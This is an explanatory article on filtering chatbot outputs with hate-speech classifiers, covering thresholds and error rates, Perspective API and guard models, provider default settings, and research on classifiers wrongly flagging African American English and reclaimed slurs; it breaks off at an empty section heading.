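# Side effects of filtering generative model outputs with hate-speech classifiers

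## How a hate-speech classifier is attached to a text generator

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It is trained on huge collections of human writing, some of it hateful, so it can produce hateful text too. Many products therefore also run a classifier, a separate program that takes a piece of text and returns a score or label for hate speech. In an output filter, the classifier checks text the model has already generated, and the product blocks, replaces or regenerates whatever the classifier flags.

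Definitions of hate speech differ somewhat between classifiers. OpenAI defines it in its developer guide as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on grounds of race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. OpenAI classifies abuse of any other group (the guide's example is chess players) as harassment.

Output filters block some harmless text and let some hateful text through, and neither error is random. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the best-known classifier of this type. The classifier too often flags African American English (a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans), reclaimed slurs, and writing by and about LGBTQ people, and it misses hate that readers need background knowledge to recognise.

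Developers use hate-speech filters mostly because they are easy to add. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compares them with the two main alternatives, cleaning the training data and training the model further. Both can require new data, expensive data filtering or slow retraining. A filter sits outside the model, so a developer can install it or change its settings without changing the model. The paper discusses image generators, but the same reasoning applies to text generators.

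### One response, step by step

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the history of an anti-gay slur. If the product screens prompts, the classifier checks the question first. If it flags the question, the model doesn't generate a response.

Checking a prompt is a different task from checking an answer, even when one classifier does both, because a risky question may have a harmless answer. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team found that public test sets disagree more about prompts than about responses, and suggested that this is because they take different approaches. Some follow a "trust-but-verify" approach, which lets a borderline prompt through on the assumption that the model will answer it safely. Others "prevent at source" and stop the prompt even if the answer would have been fine. The second approach may well block the student's question, which the first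 lets through.

If the prompt passes, the model writes its answer and the output filter scores it, usually for several kinds of harm at once. A sample response in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives a probability score of 0.11 for hate speech and 0.95 for dangerous content, and the second score is high enough to block the whole answer. The product flags text that scores above a set threshold. If the student's answer, which has to quote the slur to explain it, scores 0.6 for hate, a product with a threshold of 0.8 shows it, but one with a threshold of 0.5 does not.

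Products handle flagged answers differently. On Google Cloud, the filter empties the content field of the response and gives the model no feedback. Google's other developer service, the Gemini API, returns an error with instructions to modify the input and retry. The developer's own application therefore has to arrange any regeneration, in which the model writes a second answer to replace the first. A filter can also attach a warning and leave the text unchanged, which Microsoft calls "annotate".

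Chatbots usually stream their text, showing it as they generate it, so a classifier that needs the complete answer runs too late to stop readers from seeing it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two alternatives. By default, the service holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. In asynchronous mode, the text appears immediately while the filter runs, and the signal to stop comes within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. A reader may see a paragraph or more before the answer breaks off, and Microsoft charges the developer for the tokens generated up to that point.

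Another method is to classify every token as the model produces it, as one version of Qwen3Guard does. In its evaluation of such systems, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a whole answer as unsafe if the classifier flags it at any point. Under that rule, a long answer has many more chances to be flagged. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would stop about 9.5 percent of harmless answers 1,000 tokens long. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would differ, but a small error rate per token can still produce a large one per answer.

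### Measuring the two errors

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of hateful texts that it does not flag. The table shows both rates at two thresholds for an invented batch of 1,000 answers, 900 harmless and 100 hateful.

| Threshold | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, shown | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, shown | False positive rate | Miss rate |
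|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 855 | 80 | 20 | 5% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 891 | 60 | 40 | 1% | 40% |

Raising the threshold lets through 36 more harmless answers, but also 20 more hateful ones. With a given classifier, moving the threshold can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

AUC measures the classifier's performance independently of any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scoring would give 0.5 on average. If two hateful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless texts score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hateful text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one hateful and one harmless text. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

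The share of blocked answers that are hateful depends on how common hate is, as well as on these two rates. In the invented batch one answer in ten is hateful, far more than a modern chatbot is likely to produce. If the figure were one in 1,000, then 100,000 answers would contain 100 hateful ones, and at the lower threshold the filter would catch 80 of them. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, it would also block 4,995 harmless answers, so about 98 percent of the blocked answers would be harmless.

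Providers mostly publish measures that don't show how often a filter will block a harmless answer at a given threshold, let alone a harmless answer in a particular dialect. The Qwen Team reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches). OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. It reports 0.790 for hate and 0.711 for threatening hate, compared with 0.950 for sexual content, so hate appears to be among the harder categories. Outsiders cannot always measure the rate of wrongly blocked answers themselves. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that some commercial services, including Azure's, withhold the probability scores that measures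 of this kind require.

### Perspective and the comment classifiers

The first widely used classifiers were developed to moderate online comments. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Its main score is for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition covers more than hate speech, such as a rude remark about someone's cooking, but it may miss a politely worded case against a religious minority. Perspective has a separate score for attacks on identity, but Hartmann and colleagues found that many researchers used the toxicity score to study hate speech without mentioning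 the difference.

The score is also hard to interpret. Jigsaw normalised it on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of text, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten such comments are toxic. Researchers chose their own thresholds, commonly 0.7, and often did not report them. By contrast, OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it calibrates its scores to match the likelihood that the text belongs in the category.

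Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that demand for a standalone tool of this sort has fallen, and offers no direct help with moving to another.

Hartmann and colleagues, who surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, think its closure leaves researchers without a shared measure and unable to verify published scores by rescoring the texts. Comparisons were already unreliable while the service ran, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, and the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed. To preserve some of the scores, Hartmann and colleagues have released those for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

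They think Perspective was never fit for the central role it came to have, and they do not argue that it should have continued unchanged. They say the field should build and govern its own replacement, but they have not tested one. They also concede that Perspective looks worse than its closed competitors partly because Jigsaw published enough information for critics to examine it.

### Guard models

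The newer classifiers, called guard models, are themselves language models, adapted to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. Hate speech is usually one of several categories in that policy.

Later safety classifiers followed the design of Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023. According to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), Meta took a general model with seven billion parameters and trained it further on safety examples in six categories, so that it labels text safe or unsafe under a written policy. The policy is part of the prompt, so a developer can edit it. *Llama Guard* (2023) also reports that further training on a new policy's own dataset took less data and gave better results than training a model for that policy from scratch. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) covers four kinds of harm, including hate speech, and was trained mainly on synthetic data. WildGuard, from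 the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 92,000 labelled examples covering 13 risk categories and also detects whether a response is a refusal.

The generative version of Qwen3Guard receives the policy in its instructions, though its training labels also follow that policy. The streaming version has a classification layer that labels each token directly, so its policy is fixed in training. Qwen3Guard groups hate speech with insults, stereotypes, defamation and some kinds of misinformation under "unethical acts", so a developer who wants to block only hate speech has no separate category for it.

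Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. A developer can treat such text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On prompts from ToxicChat, a test set of real conversations with a chatbot, the four-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 69.5 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another test set, Aegis, it scores higher in strict mode, with 90.8 compared with 76.3 in loose mode. The classifier's score therefore depends on how well the chosen mode matches the test set's definition of harm. These scores cover all kinds of harm together, so they do not show how far the two modes differ on hate alone.

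Hartmann and colleagues consider guard models an improvement in one respect, because the definition of harm is at least written down in the prompt. But whoever writes the prompt then decides what counts as harm, and developers keep track of prompt versions no better than Jigsaw kept track of its models. Guard models also need a lot of compute for a filter. Stepanov and Smechov say they usually have 7 to 22 billion parameters, and every exchange requires at least one extra run of such a model. Their own Opir models are far smaller and typically return a verdict in under 30 milliseconds.

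### What runs by default

Large providers differ in how they set up these filters. Microsoft's Azure, which sells access to OpenAI's models among others, has a hate filter on from the start. It sorts text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) and by default blocks both prompts and outputs rated medium or above. Microsoft applies the same default to many other text models in its catalogue. Only customers it has approved can switch the filter off.

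Medium severity covers insults, dehumanising language and Holocaust denial. The low level, which passes by default, includes slurs quoted in research papers and text that describes identity groups positively or defends them, but also "general hate speech that targets objects, individuals or groups". Under Microsoft's definitions, a customer who tightens the filter to catch this general hate speech will also start to block text that praises a minority.

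According to Google's *Safety settings*, the hate-speech filter in the Gemini API is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and every later model because of "the model's inherent safety". Google Cloud has the same default. Developers can turn the filter on at one of three strengths. In the Gemini API, it then blocks text based on how likely the text is to be hateful, regardless of how severe the hate would be, while Google Cloud's default method considers both likelihood and severity. Only protections against a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on.

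OpenAI's moderation model is free and optional. A developer can request moderation scores for the prompt and the output, and "the model still generates normally" whatever the scores are. If the output is streamed, the scores arrive only once it is complete. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions, and warns that planned upgrades to the moderation model may require them to adjust any thresholds they have set.

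An OpenAI model comes with a filter that blocks hate speech when a company buys access through Azure, and with an optional hate-speech score when it buys from OpenAI. François and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most closed models sold this way include built-in safety mechanisms such as input and output filters. That is still broadly right, but Gemini's built-in hate-speech filter is off by default. These settings are all for developers, and the companies' own chat apps may work differently.

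### Comment classifiers and generated text

A classifier trained on human comments processes different material when it is attached to a chatbot. Stepanov and Smechov cite the ToxicChat research, which found that classifiers trained on social media did substantially worse on conversations between people and chatbots, where users give instructions and set up role-play. The evidence is better for prompts than for outputs, since the Qwen Team uses ToxicChat only to test how well prompts are classified.

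There are more specific reasons to expect trouble with outputs. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 80 words, a limit that its published documentation omits. That is enough for most comments, but it leaves most of a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs unscored. Perspective also scores each text in isolation, so it cannot take into account that the user asked for an explanation of a slur or a reply to a bigot. Chatbots also often write things that commenters seldom do, such as refusals. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content being refused.

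Guard models were meant to close this gap, and they do take the conversation as input. But safety-trained chatbots rarely produce hateful text, so the Qwen Team had to get its unsafe examples from base models, which have not had that training. The classifier was therefore trained on harmful output from a different kind of model than the one it usually checks.

Classifiers still have difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of text. The Qwen Team tested several guard models on material that included the reasoning some models write out before they answer, which is long, informal and loosely structured. WildGuard's F1 was 71.4 on this material and 94.7 on ordinary responses. Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3 and 88.9. The two test sets also differ in their labels and difficulty, so the drop cannot all be attributed to unfamiliarity. OpenAI trains its moderation model partly on real data from its own products,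 which should help, but the public datasets it uses to compare the model with Perspective consist of tweets, Reddit comments, posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront and Jigsaw's collection of online comments.

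## Why classifiers learn to read dialect and group names as hate

Classifiers learn to associate words such as "gay" with hate from their training data, usually a large set of comments or posts that people have labelled as hateful, toxic or harmless. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two faults in this data. Sampling bias arises because a lot of abuse targets marginalised groups, so the names of those groups turn up unusually often in toxic comments. Even if every label is correct, the classifier will learn to treat those names as signs of toxicity. Annotation bias arises because labellers who don't know a dialect mislabel ordinary speech in it as abuse.

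### Sampling bias and group names

In a hypothetical training set of 100,000 comments, 10 percent are toxic, and a group's name appears in 3 percent of the toxic comments and 0.5 percent of the rest. The name is therefore in 300 toxic comments and 450 harmless ones, so 40 percent of the comments containing it are toxic. If a classifier had only this word to go on, its best estimate of the chance that a comment was toxic would rise from 10 percent to 40 percent when the name appeared.

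The other words in a comment don't always offset the effect of a group's name. In a simple classifier that weighs each word separately, a name that is six times as common in toxic comments as in others multiplies the odds of toxicity by six, from 1:9 (10 percent) to 6:9 (40 percent). The rest of the sentence would have to cut the odds sixfold to bring the estimate back to 10 percent. Words like "I am a" barely change the odds because they are about equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments.

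Jigsaw's researchers ran into this problem with early toxicity classifiers, which gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced it to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments and 0.5 percent of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training set had the same share, roughly 58 percent of its comments containing "gay" were toxic, a higher share than in the invented example. Among other group names, "queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "Muslim" twice as common, while "black" was only slightly more common and "heterosexual" slightly less.

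To measure the effect on the classifier, the team put many identity terms into the same sentence templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Because only the term changes within a template, the terms themselves must cause any difference in error rates between them.

Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the most affected terms, and trained the classifier again. The differences in false positive rate between terms shrank by 29 percent. When they added 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead, the differences grew slightly. This is good evidence that the imbalance was a cause of the bias, though most of the bias remained. The classifier was a neural network that could in principle have used context to tell an insult from a self-description. The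 researchers think its training data contained too few harmless uses of these words to correct the shortcut.

A classifier can have this bias despite a good AUC. In a simulation by Dixon and colleagues, a classifier had an AUC of 0.93 on each of three sets of comments, those containing "tall", "average" and "short". Its AUC on all the comments together was only 0.79, because it scored every comment containing "short" too high, and many harmless comments with that word outranked toxic comments without it. A provider that tests each group separately could therefore report the same high AUC for all of them while its filter, which applies one threshold to everyone, blocks one group far more often.

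### Annotation bias and dialect

A sentence in African American English (AAE) need not name any group, so the imbalance in group names can't explain why classifiers flag it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues examined crowdworkers' labels in two widely used sets of tweets, one of about 25,000 from a team led by Thomas Davidson and one of about 100,000 from a team led by Antigoni-Maria Founta. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to carry the label "offensive" in the first set (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

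Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the Davidson tweets wrongly marked 46.3 percent of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English, the variety that the statistical model associates with white users. For the "abusive" label in the Founta tweets, the figures were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. The true rates for AAE may well be higher, because the team had to count errors against the crowdworkers' labels. If a worker wrongly labeled a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier did the same, the classifier's answer counted as correct.

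Overall accuracy on the Davidson tweets did not reveal the problem, since it was 94.3 percent for AAE and 87.5 percent for white-aligned English. Most of the AAE tweets were labeled "offensive", so a classifier could do well on them by flagging nearly everything. Sampling bias also contributed. Davidson's team had collected tweets by searching for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary, and some of those terms are common in everyday AAE. Only 17 percent of the tweets in the set were neither hateful nor offensive, which left few examples of harmless AAE to learn from.

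These large gaps are in the labeling of offensive and abusive language. The results were mixed for the narrower label of hate, which matters more for a hate-speech filter. The Davidson classifier wrongly labeled 0.8 percent of AAE tweets and 3.8 percent of white-aligned tweets as hate, while the Founta classifier did so for 1.7 percent and 0.8 percent, respectively. How much a filter penalizes dialect therefore depends partly on whether its developer trained it to detect hate or rudeness.

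Sap and colleagues also tested whether cues about dialect or race would change how labellers judged AAE. They collected five ratings per tweet for 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions, using different workers for each condition. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The share of ratings that called an AAE tweet offensive to anyone fell from 42.5 percent with the tweet alone to 33.1 percent with the dialect label and 30.1 percent with the race prompt. When workers rated whether a tweet offended them personally, only the race prompt made a significant difference.

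The labels therefore depend on more than the text. Ignorance of the dialect may not be the whole explanation, because the instructions in both labelled conditions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Some workers may have followed this hint, or wanted not to seem prejudiced, a possibility the paper raises. Even with the race label, workers still rated the tweets as offensive to someone nearly a third of the time.

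Labellers' beliefs, as well as their knowledge, may affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts, then had 173 people rate 571 posts in a setup closer to ordinary data collection. In the first study, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They also rated AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, and none of the measured beliefs predicted how offensive people found those posts. In the second study, conservative raters did find AAE posts somewhat more offensive.

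The team expected white and Black raters to rate AAE differently, but neither study found a difference. Recruiting more Black labellers may therefore not be enough to remove annotation bias. But the first study is a weak test of this, because it had only five AAE posts and none contained profanity or a reclaimed slur. The results on beliefs are stronger evidence about the opposite error. If many labellers play down anti-Black racism, a classifier trained on their labels will learn to miss it.

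### How much of the gap is profanity

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. These were the two above, one by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, a later one that Waseem had feminist and anti-racist activists label, and one by Jennifer Golbeck's team. They ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose language the statistical model aligned with Black or with white users. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave a negative label to Black-aligned tweets significantly more often than to white-aligned ones. Expert labellers didn't prevent this. The classifier trained on the activists' labels marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often.

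Some of the extra flags could be correct, however, if the AAE tweets in these samples contain more swearing or insults. Sap and colleagues assumed in 2019 that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect, and Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out a real difference in content. A later analysis of the Founta tweets, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020), found that certain topics were both disproportionately associated with AAE and disproportionately labelled abusive, so subject matter may also explain some of the gap.

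Davidson and colleagues tried to control for vocabulary by comparing only tweets that contained the same word, either "bitch" or the n-word spelled with a final -a. The latter is a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed to express pride or closeness. The table shows how many times as often each classifier applied a label to Black-aligned tweets as to white-aligned ones.

| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the reclaimed slur | Tweets with "bitch" |
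|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem, sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson, hate | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson, offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta, hate | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta, abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Most of the ratios move towards 1, so vocabulary explains a good part of the gap. But even with a ratio near 1, flagging the reclaimed slur penalises mostly Black users. The Founta classifier labelled 91 percent of the Black-aligned tweets containing it as hate, and 93 percent of the white-aligned ones, but the word was fifteen times as common in Black-aligned tweets.

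Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained newer neural classifiers on the Davidson and Founta tweets, then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 AAE tweets with milder ones. The share that the Davidson classifier labeled offensive fell from 96.2 to 64.1 percent, and the share that the Founta classifier labeled hateful fell from 27.9 to 5.5 percent. Four features of AAE grammar, such as the habitual "be" in "he be working out", made little difference. But the study tested grammar by comparing AAE tweets with and without each feature, so it can't show how the classifiers would treat the same sentence in standard English.

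The size of the swearing effect is uncertain. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and found an effect in the same direction, but the results depended heavily on the choice of replacement words. Some of the original swaps also changed the meaning, for example by turning "bitches" into "people".

Some evidence suggests that dialect can worsen a text's score even without profanity. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) ran six scoring tools on tweets, YouTube film reviews and spoken interviews. Texts with more African American English (AAE) expressions tended to get worse scores, and removing every sentence that contained a listed swear word made no significant difference. The effect was weaker in the interviews. Their measure of dialect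 is rough, since white interviewees used slightly more of the listed AAE expressions per interview than Black interviewees. Their matched sentences are easier to interpret. Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored "I can't forget you" at 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.76, though neither contains profanity or an insult.

Some newer studies don't address the objection. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, compared 10,000 AAE tweets with 10,000 in standard English and found that a widely used toxicity model scored the AAE tweets 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for identity hate. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless but acknowledged that some may not have been.

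These results suggest that swearing and reclaimed slurs account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it. This explanation is a poor defence of a hate-speech filter, because swearing may justify a high score for rudeness but isn't hate. A filter that blocks it as hate has made an error in any dialect.

### Guard models and machine-written labels

Guard models are often trained on different material, such as the synthetic data used for ShieldGemma. In principle this makes sampling bias easier to avoid, because a developer can generate as many harmless sentences about gay people as hateful ones. Annotation bias is harder to avoid, because a model that labels text has learned from human writing, and often from human ratings, so it may repeat the crowdworkers' mistakes about AAE. It may also repeat them more consistently than people would, so the developer would see fewer of the disagreements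 between labellers that could reveal the problem.

Current guard models still show the symptom, at least. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models. They used pairs of cases that look alike but differ in what they do, and compared each system with individual native speakers. The systems fell short of the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters.

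Sabadin and colleagues think the underlying problem is that classifiers judge a message by its wording instead of its purpose. They cite earlier results from HateCheck, a set of test sentences that includes "We fought hard for queer rights" alongside an insult using the same word. Four older classifiers correctly labeled only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea". Sabadin and colleagues attribute the gap to training data that contained plenty of friendly swearing but very little friendly use of slurs. Dixon and colleagues found the same imbalance with "gay".

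They also note that multilingual guard models rely substantially on machine-translated English safety data. If the developer keeps the English labels, any errors in them carry over into the other languages. The study compares finished systems, so it can't show whether a guard model's mistakes come from human labels, machine-written labels or the choice of training text. To separate these causes, a developer could train the same guard model twice on the same posts, once with labels from AAE speakers and once with labels from another model, and compare the false positive rates on harmless AAE.

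## Harmless dialect and reclaimed words that get blocked

Comparing AAE tweets with standard English ones can't fully separate dialect from content. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) addressed this by writing the same message in several varieties of English. They tested three filters on image-generator prompts rather than model outputs, but one of the filters, OpenAI's moderation model, also checks chatbot output.

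### One prompt in six varieties of English

Kim and colleagues started with 4,616 prompts in standard American English: 2,400 harmless ones from photo captions and 2,216 harmful ones covering 14 categories. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in African American English, Chicano English, colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. To check that the meaning had survived, the team had a second model translate every rewritten prompt back into standard English, and found negligible differences in toxicity and content between the translations and the originals.

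A filter might also flag dialect simply because it looks unfamiliar. To test this, the team added random typos to each standard English prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version. They measured this distance with CLIP, a model that turns text into numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. If a filter flags the dialect version more often than the misspelled one, unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference.

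The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each filter flagged when written in dialect and when written with matching typos. NSFW-T is an open-source classifier for unsafe text, and LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts.

| Variety | NSFW-T, dialect | NSFW-T, typos | LatentGuard, dialect | LatentGuard, typos | OpenAI, dialect | OpenAI, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
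| Standard American (unaltered) | 15.6 | – | 3.8 | – | 0.2 | – |
| AAE | 32.4 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 15.5 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 15.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 15.4 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts about twice as often in African American English (AAE) as in standard English, and nearly three times as often in Chicano English, while typos made almost no difference. One prompt describing a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the prompt in AAE, it also changed a "dynamic jump trick" to a "sick" one, so the added slang may explain part of the rise.

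The evidence that LatentGuard penalises dialect is weaker. It flagged harmless prompts 4.3 percentage points more often in AAE than in standard English, but typos alone raised the rate by 3.1 points. The evidence therefore depends on the harmful prompts, which it flagged 15.1 points more often in AAE and 3.6 points less often with typos.

The filters treat dialects differently. Indian English did not change NSFW-T's false positive rate, and Jamaican English halved it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the filters react to particular features of some dialects rather than to unfamiliar grammar in general. The CLIP distances support this for harmless prompts, since the Indian and Singaporean versions were about equally far from the originals but only the Singaporean ones raised NSFW-T's false positive rate.

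OpenAI's filter flagged only two to six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each variety. Singaporean English raised the false positive rate by 5.7 percentage points for NSFW-T, 4.8 for LatentGuard and 0.04 for OpenAI. OpenAI's small increase doesn't show that its filter handles dialect better, because the filter also missed most of the harmful prompts. It caught 30.0 percent of them in standard English, 26.9 percent in AAE and 25.4 percent in Jamaican English. For speakers of AAE and Jamaican English, its main fault in this test was that it missed more harmful prompts than it did in standard English.

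Kim and colleagues blame the training data. When they trained a classifier of the same type as NSFW-T on standard English alone, its false positive rate on each dialect differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 points on average. With 1 percent dialect in the training data, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. But GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned that model's version of each dialect. No native speakers checked the prompts, and the results don't separate hate from the other kinds of harm.

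### Thresholds and guard models

A higher threshold reduces false positives for everyone, but it doesn't necessarily make a filter treat dialects equally. Ghimire calculated the false positive rate of a widely used toxicity model at every threshold from 0 to 1. The rate was higher for African American English (AAE) than for standard English except at the extremes, where the model flags everything or nothing. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so most would pass at any ordinary threshold. The gap comes from a minority of high-scoring AAE tweets, some of which may be toxic.

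There is little comparable evidence on how current guard models treat AAE. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Of the 2,182 papers they counted as AI safety research, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. These numbers are low partly because they counted studies of biased hate-speech classifiers as ethics research. But the results still suggest that the researchers who build and test safety systems seldom check them for this problem.

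*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. Two of its researchers read a sample of 928 flagged texts that the test sets had labelled harmless, and recorded the likely cause of each error. They attributed 7 percent of the errors by OpenAI's filter to dialect and 10 percent to reclaimed words. For Perspective, the figures were 5 percent and zero, though another 23 percent of its errors involved slurs in other ways. These are shares of each filter's errors, so they depend on how much dialect the test sets contained and aren't false positive rates. The researchers also thought 10 percent of OpenAI's supposed errors were actually hateful, which means the test sets' labels were sometimes wrong.

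### Drag queens and Perspective

Reclaimed words are harder for a classifier than dialect, because the same word can be friendly from one speaker and hateful from another. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. A significant number of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The three researchers attributed this to "mock impoliteness", a concept from queer linguistics. Drag queens trade insults as a friendly practice that helps them cope with hostility from outsiders, and Perspective scored the insults without that context.

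The comparison is less absurd if the score measures only rudeness, because a white nationalist can write politely. But Perspective, used as a hate-speech filter, would have wrongly blocked the drag queens' jokes and wrongly allowed the white nationalists' posts.

### Disagreement within communities

Members of a community often disagree about which uses of a slur are friendly, so asking them is not a simple remedy. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and "bitch". They recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers. Each person labelled the posts for a slur that their community had reclaimed, which gave each post six to nine raters.

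The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. When raters judged whether and how a post reclaimed the slur, alpha was 0.18 for "bitch", 0.07 for the f-word and 0.05 for the n-word. Raters agreed somewhat more on whether a post was derogatory, but alpha was still only 0.19 to 0.33. Even when the researchers treated all kinds of reclamation as one category, raters were unanimous on only 11 to 13 percent of posts.

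Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One rater thought a tweet about women who "want a lemonade moment" referred to Beyoncé's album, while another thought it made no sense. Interviews with seven of the raters suggested that personal history also mattered. There were few raters, all had links to AI research, and none received training, so the exact figures may not hold for these communities at large. But the raters disagreed despite sharing an identity and a professional background, so a developer probably couldn't get one correct set of labels just by hiring from the right group.

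Raters also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the community, and if the author did not. Chance and colleagues compared the share of raters who said yes with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective's scores were therefore much closer to the raters' view of an outsider's post, and no post with the n-word scored below 0.40. For the f-word, the gap was almost the same for community members (0.31) and outsiders (0.30), and for "bitch" it was slightly smaller for community members (0.18) than for outsiders (0.22).

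This comparison treats Perspective's score as a probability, which is doubtful because of how Jigsaw normalised it. The individual errors are easier to interpret. Perspective gave a high score to a joke about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the British slang for a cigarette is also a homophobic slur. It also scored a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname far higher than the raters did.

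Disagreement on this scale affects what a false positive rate means. To calculate the rate, a researcher has to decide which posts are harmless, usually by a majority vote of raters. Flagging a post that raters judged harmless by four votes to two then counts as the same error as flagging one that every rater considered friendly.

### Guard models on the same 300 posts

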